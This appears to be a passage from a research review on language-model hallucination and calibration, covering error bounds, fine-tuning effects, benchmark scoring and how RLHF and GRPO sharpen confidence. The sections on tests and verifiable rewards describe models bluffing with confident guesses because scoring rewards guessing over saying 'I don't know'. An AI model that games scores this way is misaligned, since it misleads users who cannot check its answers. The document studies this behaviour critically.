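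The proof covers two ways of mislabelling a statement. The first is to give an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. That error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task, so the model generates it with more than twice that probability. The second is to give valid statements probabilities below the threshold. Suppose these statements make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the judging task. A calibrated model must then also put about 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid statements, because there are far fewer valid statements than errors and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so nearly all of it goes to errors.

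The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose the training text doesn't contain the birthdays of 1,000 people. There are 1,000 true statements about those birthdays and 364,000 false ones. A calibrated model with no information gives each of the 365,000 statements a probability of 1/365,000, which is just under the threshold of 1/364,000. It therefore labels every statement invalid, which is wrong for all the true ones, so err_iiv is 0.5. With δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.997.

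The proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of text, regardless of the kind of neural network or whether it writes one word at a time. It also makes decades of research on classification errors relevant to generated text. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so models can get them wrong.

### Facts that the training text mentions once

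To calculate the bound, we need to know how often the judging task must go wrong. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose we have 100 statements, each giving one person's birthday, and 20 of them are about people mentioned only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't mention that person. So we should expect about 20% of any further statements to be about somebody new.

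The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. The preprint and the Nature paper give the same constants.

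If a training set has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.005. The third term, which accounts for chance variation in the sample, is 0.015. The bound is therefore about 0.18 minus δ, so a well calibrated base model must give a false date in roughly 18% or more of its replies. With the same singleton rate but only 1,000 statements, the third term is 2.4, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 statements.

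The model may have memorised all 20 million one-off birthdays. The errors come from people whose birthdays are nowhere in the data, and the one-off statements only indicate how common such people are. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on dates outside the data, so those dates can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training ends. Whatever rule the model follows, it then mislabels half of the statements about those people on average, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives their whole share.

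The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in the data, and for everybody else it gives a random date as often as real text would give a date. In the example above its error rate is at most about 0.20, and no calibrated model of any size can go far below that.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained each of their simplest models on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) to predict each item in a record only from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate of half the share of one-off facts is compatible with the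 theorem only if the models were badly miscalibrated, and their miscalibration did rise with that share.

Miao and Kearns then miscalibrated models on purpose. They repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%, which moved probability towards facts the model had learned well. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, with a statistically significant reduction in six of eight set-ups. It is good evidence that making a model less calibrated can reduce the falsehoods it states. I expect this method to help less when a user asks about an obscure person, because the user picks the topic.

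The singleton rate doesn't explain every invented fact. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other articles' references, and models have been notorious for inventing them. These inventions don't contradict the singleton rate, which only sets a lower bound on errors, but they must have another cause. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks are worse than a database at storing titles.

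### Does a truthful model have to be miscalibrated?

The theorem implies that if a model never errs, δ must be large when there are facts it can't learn. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models should be "poorly calibrated". That sounds as if developers must choose between truthfulness and calibration.

The difficulty goes away because δ measures how far the model's output departs from the training text. Suppose people who write about an obscure person's birthday give the date nine times in ten and otherwise write that nobody knows it. A calibrated base model must also give a date nine times in ten, even though it cannot identify the right one. A model that always replies "I don't know" to such questions has a δ of 0.9 on them because it imitates the text badly, but it is the better assistant.

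Its stated confidence can still be exactly right. If a user asks how likely it is that the person was born on 4 May, the model can answer "1 in 365". Similarly, the model in the 100-question example answered 40 questions correctly and declined the other 60, so if it states 100% confidence in each answer, its calibration error on those answers is zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong also has no calibration error if it always gives its answers 0% confidence.

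Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, contrary to the popular claim that they are inevitable in general. For example, a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

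The reply is correct, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A useful assistant has to answer many questions it is not certain about, and it must decide which answers to withhold. This is the judging task applied to the model's own answers. If Model A in the 100-question example declined the 50 questions where its confidence is 50%, it would avoid 25 of its 30 errors but lose 25 correct answers. A model can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer, but the number of correct answers it loses depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

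Larger models aren't necessarily better at declining questions they can't answer. OpenAI gives the example of questions in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline them all, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether it can answer each one.

### Poor models and false training text

A model can also fail to learn a simple rule because it isn't suited to the task. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the sentence openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Because both end in "out of", a trigram model makes the same predictions for each. It can't match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

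Modern models have had a similar problem with counting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The model received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters were not in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which is from the same company but writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Since the two models presumably had similar training text, Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than to missing data.

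The theorem assumes error-free training text, but real text contains myths, and a base model learns to repeat them about as often as people write them. Myths differ from invented birthdays in that the model can be highly confident of them and more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the model match the myths' frequency more closely. Post-training does reduce such errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to Kalai and colleagues.

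### Fine-tuning on facts the model has not learned

In supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training, a model learns to imitate example answers written by human experts or stronger models. These answers may include facts the base model never learned. Several researchers have worried that such examples teach the model a general habit of giving confident answers that its knowledge doesn't support, because training rewards it for doing so.

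Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found some experimental support for the idea that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches models to guess. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts. As the models learned the unfamiliar ones, they began to fail on questions they had previously answered correctly. Other work, reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar training examples, which also fits this idea.

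In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment and looked for the cause. They asked small open models simple questions, such as a state's capital, many times with different prompts. They counted a fact as known if the model got it right every time and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested them on known facts that were not in the training set.

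In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. So the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

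Kaplan and colleagues taught a model to assign invented places to countries, and its accuracy on real places fell more when the invented names looked more like real ones. This suggests the model wasn't just learning to guess, because then the names shouldn't have mattered much. Some names were assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by 0 to 4 for the codes. With 10,000 facts, it fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of hybrid name, and 10.3 for fully realistic names.

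Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts cause errors mostly by interfering with old ones. The model represents "Bergadena" similarly to Milan, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also shifts its representation of Milan towards Greece. On this account, the model can give a wrong answer without becoming more willing to guess, because fine-tuning has damaged what it knew.

The experiment is convincing about forgetting, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning also teaches the model to guess. Its main measure includes only questions that the model could answer beforehand. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, where it would say less often that it doesn't know. The habit may also be triggered by realistic questions but not by strange codes.

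Interference can be reduced, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. One method updates only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and freezes the rest. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. If the developer wants the model to learn the new facts, self-distillation works better. It penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a frozen earlier copy. This cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Self-distillation also helped when the model was trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with example answers. Standard fine-tuning lost 7.4 points from the peak there, and self-distillation lost 1.7.

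### Why guessing wins on tests

Developers could train models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *c* of being right, giving that answer scores *c* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *c* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses a random date for someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

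Examiners have long known how to change this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining costs nothing, answering earns on average

$$c - (1-c)L$$

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, set *t* equal to *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 respectively. The preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Giving *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

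In the 100-question example, Models A and B both score 70 under right-or-wrong scoring if they answer everything. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, they would both score 70 − 90 = −20. Model A can raise its score to 45 − 15 = 30 by answering only the questions where it has 90% confidence. Model B's confidence is always 70%, which is below the threshold, so the best it can do is decline everything and score 0. The penalty therefore gives A a 30-point advantage for being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, an ability that plain accuracy does not reward.

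Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. It may still score a bluff above "I don't know", because its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that don't help the user but allow 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues showed the effect on a ranking by testing two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

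| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. The table also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 of those (9%) were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

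### Stating the penalty and comparing two answers

Many tests penalize wrong answers without stating the penalty to the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when an exam rewards guessing and hold back when errors are heavily penalized, as students do. The researchers tested the proposal in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA.

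Another question is whether a given scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. One such technique has the model answer the question twice, independently, and then judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know".

The first four columns of numbers below come from questions that did not mention scoring. The last two are average scores when the question stated the scoring rule, with an incentive equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

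| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Stated penalty, one answer | Stated penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of those made by Claude, which had already declined about a third of the questions. But it also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a check that a developer who counts errors would adopt. The check can't catch an error that a model repeats in both answers, and this explains many of the errors that remained.

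Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check helped at all four penalties they tried, 0, 1, 3 and 9. At 0, however, there is no reason to abstain, so they replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points because the model had two guesses to choose from, not because it admitted ignorance. The advantage of the open rubric at 0 is that a cautious model can stop abstaining, so it no longer loses the ranking.

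Penalising errors favoured the check at thresholds of 50% and above even when the question did not state the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues also show. The case for penalising errors is therefore stronger than the case for telling the model about the penalty. Telling the model still helped. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule in the question raised GPT-5's score for a single answer from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

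The models did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero when they answered once, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. The models could adjust to the size of the penalty, but they were badly overconfident about which answers had at least a 75% or 90% chance of being correct.

### Do the tests cause the guessing?

The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best way to score on a right-or-wrong test, but not that models guess because of such tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed indirect cause is that developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores, and so tend to end up with models that guess.

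This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues present no evidence of how often developers have rejected a more cautious model because it was less accurate. GPT-5-mini counts somewhat against them, since OpenAI released it although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers evidently can resist the pressure. The pressure may act more directly in post-training with verifiable rewards. If the checking program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else, a guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, so training can favor guessing even without a leaderboard.

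A second objection to open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors, is that people who ask a chatbot about a drug or a train don't state one. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated rules are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a 75% threshold and keep bluffing otherwise, and an open rubric would not reveal this. A better test for ordinary use is probably a plain question with a hidden penalty that fits the subject, but somebody has to decide how much worse a wrong answer about drug doses is than one about an acronym. Open rubrics are attractive mainly because they avoid that decision.

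The scoring also counts every reply as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, even a hedged one such as "I would guess 1912, but check this". Kalai and colleagues would like future work to handle hedged replies better.

### How often current models guess

The most useful current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts one, and abstentions count as zero. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored slightly above 0, which means that they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

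A year later the best models are far above that. As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, with 57%. The real improvement is probably larger, because the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

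The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, reach similar scores in very different ways. If the main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answers about 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and leaves about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Carbon gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. When Carbon commits to an answer, it is right about 93% of the time, against 76% for Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. A user who can't check answers should prefer Carbon, and one who can check them easily may prefer Fable 5.1.

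Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it doesn't have the right answer, it states a wrong one only 4% of the time. The rate is 11% for Carbon and works out at about 69% for Fable 5.1.

The hallucination rate, meaning the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate doubles to 10 out of 20, or 50%. The rate is a fair measure of how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it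 poorly predicts how often a user will see a falsehood.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score after subtracting errors is slightly lower. By contrast, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

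At least one prominent ranking now counts errors against models. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. A developer can therefore raise a model's score somewhat by teaching it to say "I don't know", although accuracy counts for twice as much.

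## What does post-training do to a model's confidence?

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before post-training, which included RLHF, but not afterward. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) credit that report with first observing this loss of calibration, and they found it again in several open models. Researchers are still working out why training a model to give better answers would make its confidence less accurate.

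### How maximising reward sharpens probabilities

Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities so that its answers earn more reward on average. Consider questions with two possible answers, such as which of two small towns is larger, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose the model can't distinguish between some of these questions, so it gives the same probabilities for all of them. Before training, it gives one answer to each question a probability of 60%, and those answers are right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated on these questions.

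If training changes this probability to *q*, the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest when *q* is 1. This is the same flaw as in the improper scoring rule that pays a model the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The model earns most by always giving one answer, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also keeps the text fluent. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution:

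$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero afterwards. This fits earlier work as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes it, with reinforcement learning redistributing probability among behaviours the base model already has.

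In the example, the expected rewards of the two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the preferred answer's relative weight by *e*², about 7.39. Its weight becomes 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 against 0.4, so its probability rises to about 92%. The model was calibrated and is now overconfident by 32 points. A stronger penalty, with β at 1, would raise the probability only to 65%, and a weaker one, with β at 0.05, would raise it to 99%.

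Sharpening makes the model more accurate when the software samples answers from the model's probabilities. The original model is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, because it often gives its less probable answer. The sharpened model is right 58% of the time.

Sharpening doesn't always make a model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives a popular myth 80% and the truth 20%, and the reward always favours the truth. The reward gap is then 1, and with β at 0.1 the truth's probability rises above 99.9%, so the model is nearly certain and correct. Sharpening causes overconfidence when questions look the same to the model but have different answers, because no amount of reward can teach it to tell them apart.

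The formula describes the end point of training, but developers can stop before reaching it. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but does not change the training target.

### Preference collapse

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. In the standard kind, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose people prefer the first answer 60% of the time, and the starting model already gives the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. With β at 1, the formula gives 69% and 31%, because the preference counts twice, once in the old probabilities and once in the reward.

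In the extreme case, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call preference collapse, the model practically ignores the less popular answer. They found the conditions for it in two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt, the starting model usually gave one nearly all the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so tends to be far smaller.

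An answer to "Please suggest a drink" has no correct probability, so a model that collapses onto one answer loses variety, not calibration. Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that the collapse carries over to factual questions, because a model that has learned to favour one response heavily does the same with options A to D, whether or not the option is right. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one post-trained with RLHF and three with direct preference optimization (DPO), on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. The calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.20.

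I find this explanation plausible. The experiments show overconfidence and ways to reduce it, but they do not isolate collapse as the cause. The choice of models also favours the conclusion, because Xiao and colleagues picked these four for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which did decently in their tests.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

RLHF can also distort what a model writes about its own confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a benchmark for reward models. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and recorded which version earned the higher reward. They used the reward model ArmoRM and a DPO model, Tulu 2, which can serve as a reward model because DPO training teaches it to rank answers.

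| What the model had to choose between | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse answer, no scores: chose the better | 92% | 75% |
| Same good answer, high or low score: chose high | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad answer, high or low score: chose high | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with a low score, worse with a high one: chose the better | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM preferred the high score on a bad answer in 87% of cases, where a good judge would prefer the low score. In the last row, adding a line of text made it choose the worse answer more than half the time. Tulu 2 had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

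Leng and colleagues also asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. The ratings were spread out before training and clustered near the top afterwards. When they corrected the reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers, calibration error on primary-school mathematics problems was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, which suggests the reward model's bias contributes to the overconfidence.

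This bias probably isn't the main cause of overconfidence in ordinary RLHF, though. Leng and colleagues note that the usual preference data seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the bias would rarely affect the reward. A general bias towards confident phrasing would matter more, but they tested only appended numerical scores.

### Training with verifiable rewards

A program that checks answers has no taste for confident wording, so RLVR removes the reward model's bias. It does not remove the sharpening. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one question and scores each by how far its reward is from the group's average:

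$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If six of ten sampled answers are right, each right one scores +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22, and training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all ten answers are the same, they all get the same reward, so a model that always gives one wrong answer to a question gets no signal to become less sure of it. The original version of GRPO included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) write in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that dropping it has become common practice, which means setting β to zero in the formula.

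Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on competition problems from 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, since ordinary ECE can fall just because accuracy improves. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so confidence had grown faster than accuracy. Their formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so the result for a long solution would be close to zero. The reported figures are presumably averages per token, which are less informative about whether the final answer is right.

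Under a reward for correctness alone, a model can do equally well by putting all its probability on one correct response or by spreading it over several. Ma and colleagues claim to prove that every optimal model does the first, which is too strong. Still, nothing in the reward discourages a model from concentrating its probability, and extreme probabilities learned on the training questions can carry over to similar questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

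Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples per task. The table shows accuracy and ECE for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
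| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |

GRPO lowered calibration error in all twelve combinations of model and dataset tested. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, but the smallest model's accuracy rose by 6.2 points while its calibration error fell by 5.5, as one would expect if its confidence hardly moved. The models were nearly certain of everything both before and after GRPO. They were released Qwen3 models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the results from before GRPO do not describe a model fresh from pretraining.

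Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models to find out why GRPO didn't help. On CommonsenseQA, the final answer had a probability above 0.99 in at least 97% of the responses, whether or not it was correct. GRPO can only reinforce responses the model sometimes produces, and the starting models almost never gave an answer a probability like 70% after reasoning. Most of the models' certainty comes from the reasoning, since the last token mostly repeats a conclusion already written there. The supervised models had learned to answer without reasoning, so part of their advantage in the table may come from that difference rather than from the loss.

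*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the result to the confidence that models state in words. Models trained with RLVR remained miscalibrated, and rewarding correct answers was not enough to change the confidence they stated.

### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect confidence differently. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pushes probabilities towards the rates in the data. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, raise the probability of any token that leads to more reward than expected, and keep raising it even when the advantage is slight.

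DPO does minimise a cross-entropy loss, but that loss scores predictions of which of two answers people prefer, not of how often each answer occurs. If people prefer the first answer 60% of the time and the model starts by giving it 60% of the two answers' combined probability, the loss is lowest when the log-odds have grown by log(1.5)/β. With β at 0.1, the first answer's share rises to 99%. A model trained with DPO can therefore match how often people prefer each answer and still give the answers extreme probabilities.

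Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven question sets. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence by the probabilities of the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
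|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but both lowered the calibration error. Xie and colleagues, like Yaldiz and colleagues, attribute this to higher accuracy. The table does show that supervised training was far better, and that DPO slightly weakened the model's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment can't show how much damage the first round did.

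It is also a favourable test for supervised training, because the training data included the "is this answer correct?" questions that Xie and colleagues later used to measure confidence. The model therefore learned the tested skill directly with a proper loss. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example conversations doesn't include such questions. The comparison of pretrained, supervised and DPO versions of Mistral-7B described earlier is better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, and there too most of the damage appeared after DPO.

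Xie and colleagues show that sharpened confidence can make it harder to control how often a system looks up information. Their system answers trivia questions from memory and looks up documents only if its confidence falls below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, because almost all of its confidence values were below 0.1 or above 0.9. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, and looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every question.

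### Higher confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

Assistants learn to play one role in a conversation, and this format itself affects their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six post-trained models multiple-choice questions with each of the four options in turn as the answer, placed either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the assistant's own, by 16 percentage points when they measured it by the probability of the token "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, because it would lead a model to favour the user's answer.

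A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. The bias toward answers presented as the model's own also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods, and on open questions, including mathematics problems.

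Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. This reduced the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average and needs no training, so a user can try it by pasting an answer into a new conversation. However, three quarters of the options in the main test were wrong and the models were overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence across the board would have reduced the error. The wording of the percentage question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer". The method is a good way to reduce overconfidence, but there is less evidence that it helps a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

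### How much the effect varies

Post-training is a reasonable trade-off overall. Across the same six models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 2.7 to calibration error. As Kalai and colleagues noted, post-training also reduces common misconceptions, and on questions that involve them, a reward that favours the truth can improve both accuracy and calibration.

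The damage also depends on the model and the task. Among the released models that Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-4 with 9 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.016 when choosing the right ending for a sentence, but 0.315 when judging its own answers to trivia questions. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was poorly calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.357 and 0.411.

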